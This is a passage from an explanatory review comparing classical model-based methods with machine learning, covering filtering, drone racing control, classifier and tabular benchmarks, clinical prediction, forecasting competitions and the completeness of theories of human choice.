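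KalmanNet's poor velocity estimates may come partly from a criterion mismatch, because it was trained to minimise only position error. The classical filter also had a richer set of motion models, while KalmanNet used only a constant-acceleration model. So this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the gain.

*Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compares classical filters with neural networks on five simulated systems. The filters had the exact equations and noise levels of each system. The networks, with about 100,000 parameters each, had no equations and learned from 20,000 trajectories with known states. The table gives the typical error of the best method of each kind.

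| System | Best classical filter | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Object re-entering the atmosphere | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| Target seen only by its bearing | 180.9 | 168.1 |
| Chaotic weather-like system | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Pendulum with several links | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 0.287 | 5.702 |

In four cases the network came close to the classical filter or slightly beat it, and in the fifth the extended Kalman filter was about twenty times more accurate. The most successful networks, from the Mamba family, carry a compressed state forward from step to step much as a Kalman filter does, and Liu and colleagues attribute their success to this resemblance. But the study measures the value of knowing the equations, and it does not show which method would perform better if the equations were wrong.

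### Racing a drone with a plan or with a reward

In drone racing, a four-rotor drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of controlling the drone.

Optimal control uses an explicit model of the drone's physics and searches for the commands that minimise a cost function. Minimising flight time takes hours of computation, so engineers split the problem. They first compute the fastest trajectory offline. In flight, a program repeatedly computes the commands that would keep the drone closest to that trajectory over the next short stretch, and carries out only the first of them. Song and colleagues call this trajectory tracking. In a more flexible version, contouring control, the plan specifies only a path through space, and the program balances speed along the path against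 distance from it.

In reinforcement learning, a neural network controls a simulated drone, collects rewards and adjusts its parameters to collect more. Song and colleagues rewarded it at each step k by

‖g − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g − p_k‖ − 0.01‖ω‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. A drone that moves from 5.0 to 4.8 metres from the gate while rotating at 8 radians per second earns 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. A crash costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10. The reward includes no planned path.

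Both approaches used the same simplified physics, which treats the drone as a rigid body. Song and colleagues tested the controllers from 50 starting positions in a simulator with this physics plus some random variation, in one with more realistic aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
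| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The table shows that, on the simplified physics, the learned controller was the slowest of the three but never failed. It gave up about a fifth of a second per lap for a safety margin that helped when the physics changed.

The zero success rates exaggerate how badly optimal control does in practice, since engineers can make it safe by slowing it down. Earlier work flew the planned trajectory on a real drone with a 100 per cent success rate by planning with less thrust than the motors could give, but the lap took 6.12 seconds. After an expert tuned it by hand, contouring control completed its laps in 5.8 seconds on average. Reinforcement learning was still about half a second faster. Its training also randomly varied the simulated drone's thrust and drag, which makes a controller more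 tolerant of errors in the simulated physics. All the real flights had near-perfect position readings from a motion-capture system.

### Swapping the objectives

The results so far compare two methods that also had different objectives. Song and colleagues separated the effects of method and objective by using reinforcement learning to train a network on the objective that optimal control had used, following the planned trajectory, with the same weights on each kind of deviation. They also trained a network on the progress reward, this time without random variation in the physics, so that its tolerance could not come from that variation.

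| Method | Objective | Simplified simulator | Realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | Follow the plan | Optimal lap time | Fails |
| Reinforcement learning | Follow the plan | Optimal lap time | Fails |
| Reinforcement learning | Progress to the next gate | Passes every gate | Passes every gate |

When given the same objective as optimal control, reinforcement learning followed the plan less accurately in both simulators. With the progress reward, the same learning algorithm produced a controller that coped with the realistic simulator. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms optimal control because "it optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimiser.

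The plan is fragile because the fastest trajectory uses nearly all the available power and leaves little for corrections. Suppose the plan requires a drone to accelerate from rest at 20 metres per second squared for one second, which covers 10 metres, but a weak battery reduces the acceleration by a tenth. The drone is then a metre behind and already at full power. The tracking objective rewards getting back to the planned point, even if that means cutting the corner before a gate. The progress reward depends only on the positions of the drone and the gate, so a drone that falls behind loses time but is not pulled off course.

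All the controllers relied on the same false assumption about physics, so that assumption alone does not explain why some crashed. It caused the most trouble when engineers used it to work out a full plan in advance and then made following that plan the controller's goal. A more detailed aerodynamic model in the planner might have helped, but the learned controller succeeded without one.

Unlike the Kalman filter's users, the drone's engineers could not simply replace the objective. The usual optimal-control software needs a cost that changes smoothly as the drone's path changes, and the progress reward jumps when the target switches from one gate to the next. The engineers chose trajectory tracking partly because their method could handle it. Optimal control with the progress objective is therefore the one combination that remains untested.

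### Control methods that optimise the task directly

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, tried that combination with a method that doesn't need a smooth cost. At each step, their program makes 8,192 random variations of its current sequence of commands, uses the physics model to simulate where each would take the drone over the next 0.6 seconds, and averages them, giving much more weight to those with lower cost. The cost is based on progress towards the next gate, with a penalty for straying from a gate while passing it and a rule for when to switch to the next one. The penalty and the rule were added by hand because without them the drone might miss the gate or hover at it.

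The method flew without a planned path. It took 17.16 seconds to fly three laps of the hardest of three simulated tracks, against 17.10 for contouring control with a standard solver. On a small real drone it took 6.56 seconds, close to the theoretical optimum of 6.33 that Zhao and colleagues had computed. But contouring control with the standard solver took only 5.84 seconds, so the computed optimum was not a true lower limit.

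A classical controller can therefore optimise the task's own objective, but this one gained no clear advantage from it. The study does not test the claim about robustness, because the simulation used exactly the physics that the controllers assumed, and Zhao and colleagues did not fly a learned controller for comparison. It is still an open question whether a controller with an explicit model and the progress objective would cope with wrong physics as well as Song's network did.

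Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) studied a different task, in which a drone follows a moving target point. Their paper, *Leveling the Playing Field*, argues that earlier comparisons favoured reinforcement learning because researchers trained the network on the task but tuned the classical controller by hand, often while the drone was hovering. Their own classical controller is a fixed formula with eight adjustable gains. They tuned these automatically on the same reward and trajectories as the network, and gave both controllers the same preview of the target's path.

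The gap shrank to almost nothing. Out of a possible 15 points, the network scored 14.2 and the formula 13.4 on an ordinary drone. On a drone with an arm attached, the network scored 13.6 and the formula 13.8. The network recovered faster from a large initial error but stayed slightly off the target, whereas the formula eventually settled on it.

Learning alone did not make the network tolerant of wrong physics either. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained both controllers without modelling the motors' delays and limits and then added these to the simulation, the network's score fell to 2.9, while the classical controller still scored 12.7. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that learning to follow a reference on simplified physics is fragile, but the classical controller had the same objective and was not fragile here.

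A learned controller may fail to find a good solution even with a good objective. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained networks to bring a skidding car back under control as quickly as possible. A network that had first learned to race, and so to drift, recovered from more of 294 starting conditions than either a nonlinear model predictive controller or a network trained on recovery alone. Learning to race had given the first network a better starting point for training, so the second network's shortfall was computation error, meaning that gradient descent had stopped at a worse solution.

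Kunapuli and colleagues also found a gap that remained when both methods had the same objective. In their test, a drone with an arm had to catch a thrown ball. When the drone had about two seconds to reach the ball, the classical controller caught 97 per cent, roughly as many as the networks. With 1.1 seconds, it caught 37 per cent, while a network with the same information about the drone's position caught 75 per cent. The classical controller computes the desired acceleration, then the tilt that would produce it, and corrects the two in separate loops. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that this division makes it too slow for the most agile manoeuvres. If they are right, tuning its eight gains further will not help, and it needs a different structure.

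## Does the gap survive a fair benchmark?

The radar and drone researchers changed one part of a comparison at a time. Most researchers instead run several methods on a collection of data sets and rank them. The ranking depends on how carefully they tuned each method, which data sets they picked, how large those data sets are and how they score the errors. A weak baseline can make neural networks look better than they are on any benchmark, as the Kalman filter with estimated noise levels did.

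### Hand's argument and the replies

David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that newer classification methods brought much smaller practical gains than their inventors suggested. Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, took a random sample of ten standard data sets and looked up the lowest error rate he could find in the literature for each. He compared it with linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, and with a rule that assigns every case to the largest class. He then calculated how much of the possible improvement Fisher's method achieves:

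(error of the largest-class rule − error of discriminant analysis) / (error of the largest-class rule − lowest published error)

The table gives six of the ten data sets. Its last column divides the error of discriminant analysis by the lowest published error.

| Data set | Largest-class rule | Discriminant analysis | Lowest published error | Share of improvement | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
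| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Vehicles | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

The share was at least about 85 per cent on all ten. Hand's explanation is that the first variables and the simplest boundary capture the strongest patterns, and later refinements overlap with them. Suppose every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. The first predictor explains 25 per cent of the outcome's variance, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4, although each would explain 25 per cent on its own.

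Hand then argued that problems in real applications, such as changing populations, outweigh the small gains that remain. He built a decision tree and a linear discriminant rule on 2,500 customers of a British bank and tested both on later borrowers. The tree's mistakes cost less at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have learned how the first 5,000 had turned out until about the time the 40,000th customer applied, too late to use the tree while it was clearly better.

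Errors in the labels are another reason. If 5 per cent of the customers in each class have the wrong label, customers with a true default risk of 10 per cent appear to have a risk of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 per cent. A bank that intends to decline everyone above 10 per cent will then decline everyone above 5.6 per cent, and a model that fits the labels more closely will reproduce this mistake more exactly. The definition of a class can also be arbitrary. Lenders often count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, but could later change this to four.

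The journal printed several replies. In *Comment* (2006), Jerome Friedman, who had developed gradient boosting, preferred to compare error rates by their ratio. Discriminant analysis made at least 45 per cent more errors than the best method on more than half of the data sets, and nearly six times as many on one. Friedman wrote that if a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted the example but said he would not put much trust in a fall in error rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 where the population changes quickly. The better measure depends on the application, and the ratio seems right for postcodes.

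Robert Stine (2006), in another *Comment*, objected that artificial examples can support any argument. He constructed four predictors that correlate equally with the outcome and whose noise cancels when all four are added. One predictor explains 11 per cent of the variance, two explain 33 per cent, three explain 56 per cent and all four explain 100 per cent. Real data can also behave this way. Robert Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, mostly supported Hand but found exceptions in his results for very small decision trees. On 4 of his 15 data sets, a second level of questions improved accuracy more than the first had, by up to 20.8 percentage points.

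Hand and Friedman shared Efron's suspicion of comparisons that researchers run on their own methods. Hand added that, over the years, some methods do well on the standard data sets by chance. Friedman advised readers to ignore the apparent winner of a study and look at the ranking of the other methods, in which the researchers have less at stake. Hand quoted the "ping-pong theorem", a joke Bruce Hoadley made in the discussion of Breiman's paper. If Hoadley's team showed Breiman its best result, he could beat it with a random forest, and if he then showed them his result, they could beat it with a better scorecard.

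In *Comment* (2006), the credit-scoring practitioner Ross Gayler described why this happens. Where a simple regression fits badly, a skilled modeller adds variables by hand, such as an interaction between two existing ones. This can remove a false assumption before anyone compares the methods. Gayler suggested that researchers measure how much effort each technique needs to reach a given fit.

Discriminant analysis makes assumptions that are false for most of Hand's data sets, but its error rate was never more than 7.5 percentage points above the lowest published one. That difference may have other causes, such as tuning, and the lowest of many published error rates is probably partly due to chance. The table therefore puts an upper limit on how much error the false assumptions could have added relative to the best methods of 2006, but it doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

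### Trees and networks on tables

Tabular data consist of rows for cases and columns for unlike quantities such as age, income and postcode. On such data the main rivals of deep networks for many years were gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree asks questions about one column at a time, such as whether a house is larger than 100 square metres, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. Gradient boosting adds many small trees, one after another:

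F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η × tree_m(x)

With squared error, each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose houses sell for 300,000 euros on average, and the first tree predicts that large ones sell for 40,000 more and small ones for 40,000 less. If the learning rate η is 0.1, the model now predicts 304,000 for large houses and 296,000 for small ones, and the second tree fits the remaining errors. For other loss functions, each tree approximates the change in predictions that would reduce the loss fastest. The best-known programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

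Boosted trees, like random forests, are not classical models. Comparing them with neural networks can therefore show which inductive biases suit tabular data, but not whether false assumptions limit the performance of classical models.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with deep learning on 45 data sets with up to 10,000 training cases each. They tried about 400 random settings of each method on each data set, and the tree-based models performed better at every tuning budget. They then altered the data to find out why.

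- They smoothed the outcomes in the training data, which removed irregular patterns. This made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the networks, so the networks had probably not been learning those patterns.
- They removed the least informative columns, which narrowed the gap between trees and simple networks. Adding columns of random noise widened it.
- They rotated the data, replacing the columns with random mixtures of them. The networks then beat the trees.

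The rotation test shows most clearly where the trees' advantage came from. Columns such as age and weight are meaningful on their own, and a tree uses this by splitting on one at a time. Rotation mixes the columns, so a simple split on age becomes a split on a combination of all of them. A standard network assumes that all directions in the data are alike, which was unsuitable in these experiments because it then had to learn which ones mattered.

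Grinsztajn and colleagues left out any data set on which an untuned linear or logistic regression came within 5 per cent of both an untuned network and untuned boosted trees. That makes sense for comparing trees with networks, but it removes the cases in which a simple model was good enough, so the benchmark is unsuitable for estimating how often classical models fall behind.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The others included duplicates, images turned into tables and data with no real prediction task. Twelve of the data sets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had used met the *TabArena* criteria.

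Erickson and colleagues ran up to 200 random settings of each method and ranked the methods in two ways, using the same data and fitted models. When they used only the best setting of each method, CatBoost came first. When they averaged the predictions of several settings, the top three were TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP, and CatBoost fell to fourth. TabM and RealMLP are neural networks. An ensemble that combined trees and networks beat every single method, and they called the choice between the two a "false dichotomy".

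### A network trained on artificial tables

On tables with up to 10,000 rows, a different kind of network came first in TabArena. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, had introduced a transformer that learns how to predict from tables in general before it receives the user's table. Its training data are artificial. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), which describes a later version, explains how the designers generate them. In outline, training repeats four steps on millions of tables:

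1. Draw the size of the table, the number of columns and the difficulty of the problem at random.
2. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on some of the others. Such a diagram with its formulas is a structural causal model.
3. Send random noise through the diagram to produce rows, and choose some variables as columns and one as the outcome.
4. Hide the outcomes of some rows and adjust the transformer so that it gives them a higher probability.

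When a user supplies a real table, the transformer's parameters stay fixed. It takes the whole table as input, including the known outcomes, and predicts the missing ones in one pass.

This training makes the network approximate a Bayesian calculation, as a small example shows. Suppose every artificial table has one yes-or-no column. In half the tables the outcome agrees with the column 90 per cent of the time, and in the other half it agrees 50 per cent of the time. The network receives five rows, and all but the last agree. A 90 per cent table produces this sequence with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066, and a 50 per cent table with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.031. The table is therefore a 90 per cent table with probability 0.68, and the next row agrees with probability 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.77. A network that minimises log loss learns to output 0.77 without being programmed to do this calculation,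 because the next row agrees 77 per cent of the time among all the artificial tables that begin this way.

The artificial tables therefore act as a Bayesian prior written by a person. If the outcome in a real table were usually the opposite of the column, the network in the example would still never give agreement a probability below 0.5, however many rows it received. TabPFN's actual prior is far broader and favours simple causal diagrams. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) identifies the choice of prior as one of the method's two key ideas, along with using a transformer to approximate the Bayesian prediction. A deep network thus carries explicit assumptions about how data arise, much as the models of Breiman's data modellers did, but its assumptions cover a huge family of processes instead of one.

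### The ranking in 2026

By 2026, pretrained networks of this kind led the standard rankings of methods for tables. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a pretrained network with its default settings or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. Grinsztajn himself was by then the first-named contributor to *TabPFN-3* (2026), whose most accurate version beat every competitor outside the TabPFN family by over 200 Elo points on TabArena. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, means winning about three comparisons in four.

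The size of the lead depends on the data. The newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that pretrained networks won about 83 per cent of the time on TabBench V2, a collection of 189 classification tasks. All the tasks use random splits, so the test rows come from the same source as the training rows.

In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) included harder cases and argued that the split between training and test data should imitate how people will use the model. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random selection of them, but a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. Some of their data sets also have grouped splits, in which the test rows come from a hospital or country absent from the training data.

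On these 142 data sets, pretrained networks were significantly better than all other methods on half and at least matched the best of them on another 20 per cent. They lost on the remaining 42. They appeared to do badly on data with a time order, on tables with many columns and on columns with many categories. However, when Purucker and colleagues analysed these and other properties together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and using grouped splits were significant. More than half of the data sets with a time order were also very large, which explained most of the apparent effect of time order. On two of the grouped data sets, replacing the grouped split with a random one drastically changed the ranking of the methods.

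The weakness on grouped data may come from a false assumption in the prior. A network trained mainly on tables whose test rows come from the same groups as the training rows tends to predict as if this were always true. Prior Labs changed the artificial tables used to train TabPFN to include more cases in which the test rows come from a new group. The new version matched the best tuned methods on grouped data sets of up to 100,000 rows.

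Prior Labs' switch to new artificial training tables is the closest the tabular benchmarks come to testing an assumption by changing it, but it is not a clean test because Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it reads the columns. On some grouped data sets, the company also showed the model which group each row belonged to, whereas the benchmark's usual procedure drops that column. Training the same network on both the old and new tables would isolate their effect.

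*Beyond IID* comes from researchers with a stake in the results. Several work for Prior Labs and others helped build competing models, though they found weaknesses in their own products. Prior Labs still reports that tuned and combined neural networks without pretraining do best on very large tables.

### Predicting patients' outcomes

Medical researchers have compared logistic regression with machine learning many times, often on a few hundred or a few thousand patients. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 such studies in 2019, with 282 separate comparisons. They sorted the comparisons by risk of bias, meaning the risk that a flaw in the method favoured one side, such as choosing a model's variables using the same patients it is later tested on. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk, machine learning had no advantage on average. In the 137 with a high risk, its advantage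 was large enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

Later reviews have found the same problems. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* covers patients who had a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries. Machine learning predicted major bleeding slightly better than traditional risk scores, but all the studies had a high risk of bias, and only one of the algorithms had been tested on patients from elsewhere. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found that cancer studies used poor methods and too few patients, and noted that reviews of regression models had found similar faults.

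For stroke, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review attributes the weaker machine-learning results to small samples and overfitting. Small test sets could also have produced some of the highest scores by chance.

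Logistic regression's assumption about the log-odds is seldom exactly true of patients, but the low-bias comparisons suggest that it does little harm to predictions at these sample sizes. The reviews do not show that the assumption is harmless in general, because a flexible method might perform better with many more patients, as the crossover in the bus route example suggests. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that no method is best everywhere and that better data would improve clinical predictions more than complex models would.

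Pretrained networks have not consistently outperformed other machine learning methods on medical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches the conclusion in its title. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on small diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885) datasets, though both differences were within the variation between runs. XGBoost scored higher on two intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). Neither method uses a classical model of disease, so these results only inform the choice between two flexible methods.

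### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, organised by Spyros Makridakis, partly remedy biased comparisons between forecasting methods. Entrants submit forecasts before they know the outcomes, so they cannot choose favourable data or tune their methods on the test results.

In the 2018 M4 competition, entrants forecast 100,000 series, many of them short. The main benchmark averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, a classical method that forecasts from a weighted average of past values and gives older values less weight. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network and beat the benchmark by nearly 10 per cent. Smyl fitted the smoothing parameters separately for each series but trained the network on many series together. A method that learns from one short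 series has little data, so the pure machine-learning entries probably did worse more because of estimation error than because of their assumptions.

Machine learning clearly won the M5 competition of 2020, which used 42,840 related series of sales at the American retailer Walmart. Most of the leading entries used LightGBM, and the winning forecast was 22.4 per cent more accurate than the best benchmark, which was again exponential smoothing. Still, only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. The LightGBM models could learn from thousands of products at once and use prices and holidays, while the smoothing benchmark used only each product's own past sales. The gap therefore reflects extra information and pooled data as well as any accuracy lost to false assumptions.

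### One linear layer against transformers

Around 2021, researchers published several transformers for long-range forecasting, such as predicting the next 96 hours of electricity use. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) compared them with an "embarrassingly simple" model, a single linear layer. The layer predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the past values, with a separate set of fixed weights for each future value. Predicting 96 hours from the previous 336 takes 32,256 weights. The linear layer beat the transformers, although its structure is far more restrictive.

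*Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023) suggests that the transformers may have looked strong before only because they predict the whole future period at once, which a linear layer can also do. The classical alternative is to fit a model that forecasts the next step and apply it repeatedly.

Suppose a series has mean zero and variance 1. Today's value has a correlation of 0.5 with tomorrow's and 0.45 with the value two days ahead. An analyst who assumes that each value depends only on the previous one forecasts tomorrow's value as 0.5 times today's. Applying this rule twice gives a two-day forecast of 0.25 times today's value, with a mean squared error of 0.838. Fitting the two-day forecast directly gives 0.45 times today's value and an error of 0.798. If the assumption were true, the two-day correlation would be 0.25 and the two methods would agree.

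As with the Kalman filter's noise settings, the false assumption skews the fit, and fitting to the real task corrects it. If a transformer beats a repeated one-step forecast, its lead may come partly from the false assumption, so it is weak evidence that the task needs a transformer.

Other researchers then published improved linear models, crediting each improvement to a change in the architecture. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proved that several popular ones are essentially identical, so any sizeable difference between their reported scores must come largely from the training or the evaluation. Linear layers also have limits, since fixed weights cannot easily follow a series that suddenly changes its behaviour.

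### Pretrained forecasters

Since 2024, companies have trained large networks on many time series so that the networks can forecast a new series without further training. By late 2025, such models, including Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, ranked above two classical methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, on public leaderboards such as GIFT-Eval. The classical methods in these rankings were fitted automatically to each series separately. An expert might do better by adding known causes, such as holidays or price changes, but the rankings do not measure this.

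Pretraining can also make a comparison unfair in a new way, because the training data may have included the test series or close relatives of them. TabPFN avoids this problem because its training tables are artificial. It can be used for forecasting by making each date a row, with columns such as the day of the week. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, without special training on time series, beat the company's own forecasting version of TabPFN-3 on fev-bench, a public collection of forecasting tasks. Both are pretrained networks, so the result does not measure the gap between either one and a carefully tuned statistical model.

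## What do black-box predictors reveal about theories of human choice?

Economists and psychologists who study how people choose use the performance gap between methods to estimate how much a theory misses. They train a flexible learner on the same choices that the theory tries to explain, then measure how much better it predicts them than the theory does. They call such a learner a black box because it predicts choices without giving a readable account of how people make them.

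### Expected utility and prospect theory

Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 10 dollars. Experimenters ask people for its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount they would value as much as the ticket.

Expected utility theory assumes that people attach a utility u(z) to each prize z and weight the utilities by their probabilities. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals this weighted sum. With the common formula u(z) = z^α, a ticket that pays 100 dollars with probability p has a certainty equivalent of

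100 × p^(1/α)

When α is 0.8, the ticket is worth 5.62 dollars. Every such ticket is worth less than its expected value if α is below 1, and more if α is above 1.

Many people, however, value long shots at more than their expected value and near-certainties at less. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, allows for this by replacing each probability with a weight, for which researchers often use the formula

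w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ and γ are both 0.5, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 1/7 and a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.6. If value also rises in proportion to money, a one-in-ten chance of 100 dollars is worth 14.29 dollars and a nine-in-ten chance is worth 60. Without probability weighting, no single α can produce both numbers. An α of about 0.21 makes the nine-in-ten chance worth 60 dollars but the one-in-ten chance worth less than a cent. Prospect theory also treats losses separately from gains.

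### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure of how much of the predictable variation in behaviour a theory captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is seldom zero, because people disagree. Suppose three people value the same ticket at 10, 14 and 18 dollars. The best single prediction is 14, which has a mean squared error of 10.67. A theory that predicts 12 has an error of 14.67, and a naive rule that predicts 8 has an error of 46.67. The naive rule's error is 36 above the minimum, and the theory removes 32 of that, so its completeness is 32/36, or 89 per cent.

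Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average training answer for each lottery and assumes nothing about how answers to different lotteries are related. Their data were 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich had given for 50 two-outcome lotteries, half of them over losses. The naive rule predicts each lottery's expected value.

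| Method | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The best-fitting exponent for expected utility was 0.98, which makes the theory almost the same as the naive rule. One would expect this if the fit had to balance overvalued long shots against undervalued near-certainties. The best-fitting values of δ and γ were 0.5 and 0.525, close to those in the example.

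Prospect theory's error is still 65 per cent of the naive rule's, but nearly all of it comes from disagreement between people, which no formula that uses only prizes and probabilities can predict. A researcher who wants better predictions should therefore look for new inputs instead of a new formula. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries. With a separate table for each group, the error on the other lotteries was 55.45.

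They also tested a theory of how people play a game for the first time. Each of two players picks one of three actions, and the payoffs depend on both picks. In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random players, and others choose the best reply to a mixture of less sophisticated players. On one collection of games, the model predicted the wrong action 49 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for guessing and 41 per cent for the lookup table, so its completeness was 68 per cent. Its completeness was 67 per cent on a second collection and 97 per cent on games where one action was by far the best reply to random play. Completeness therefore depends on which problems the experimenters choose, and easy games can make a theory look nearly complete.

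Theories did much worse at explaining how people imitate chance. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, collected 21,975 strings of eight imaginary coin tosses that people had tried to make look random. Two leading theories hold that people avoid repeating recent tosses. The better of them captured 13 per cent of the predictable variation when predicting the eighth toss from the first seven, and 15 per cent when distinguishing human strings from truly random ones. The predictable variation was itself small, as the lookup table reduced squared error only from 0.25, the result of always answering "50 per cent", to 0.2439 in the first task and 0.2422 in the second.

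The theories could have fallen short because they left out relevant information or because they combined the information they had badly. To find out which, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a decision tree on quantities that the research literature already considered important, such as the number of heads and the lengths of runs. Its completeness was 93 per cent on the first task and 81 per cent on the second. A tree limited to two splits, to match the theories' two parameters, still reached 38 and 53 per cent. Researchers had therefore known roughly which quantities mattered, and much of the gap came from the formulas they had used to combine them. However, the small tree was more flexible than its two splits suggest, because it could choose which quantities to split on from 55 candidates in the first task and 66 in the second.

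### How good is the estimate of the best achievable error?

A lookup table needs many answers to each problem. If prizes and probabilities vary continuously, most problems occur only once, and researchers have to use another flexible learner, such as a neural network. Because that learner may also miss patterns, its accuracy is only a lower bound on what can be predicted, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out. If its error is above the true minimum, the denominator of completeness is too small and the theory looks more complete than it is. For example, if the lowest achievable error on the Zurich lotteries were 60 instead of 65.58, the completeness of prospect theory would be 83 per cent instead of 95.

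The objection makes little difference for those lotteries. The table estimates each average from about 160 training answers, which adds roughly 65/160, or 0.4, to its error, as with the average delays at bus stops. Subtracting this from the table's error lowers prospect theory's completeness only to about 94 per cent. Halving the data raised the table's error only to 65.68, and an ensemble of decision trees had an error of 65.65, so another model probably could not predict much more from the same inputs.

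Elsewhere the bound may be looser, which matters more when a theory and a black box predict equally well than when the black box does better. If a black box reliably predicts new cases better than a theory, the theory must be missing something predictable. If they tie, both may be missing it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews results of both kinds. Economic theories come close to flexible learners in predicting certainty equivalents for simple lotteries and average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They do much worse on lotteries with unknown probabilities, first and repeated play in games, and choices between pairs of lotteries. These shortfalls are more secure findings than the near-ties, where more data could still reveal patterns that both methods now miss.

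### Restrictiveness

A theory can have high completeness because it describes people correctly, or because it is so flexible that it would fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish the two by fitting theories to invented behaviour. They generated 100 random sets of certainty equivalents that met some basic conditions, such as that each lies between the two prizes and that a better ticket is never worth less. They then fitted the theory to each set f and calculated

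distance from f to the theory's best fit / distance from f to the naive rule

where the distance is the mean squared difference. Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio. It is 0 for a theory that can fit all the invented behaviour, and 1 for a theory that fits it no better than the naive rule.

On the lotteries over gains, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of only 0.29, meaning that it captured, on average, 71 per cent of the variation in hypothetical behaviour, compared with 95 per cent for real behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the theory.

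| Parts of the theory left free | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Both weighting parameters only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value of money and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

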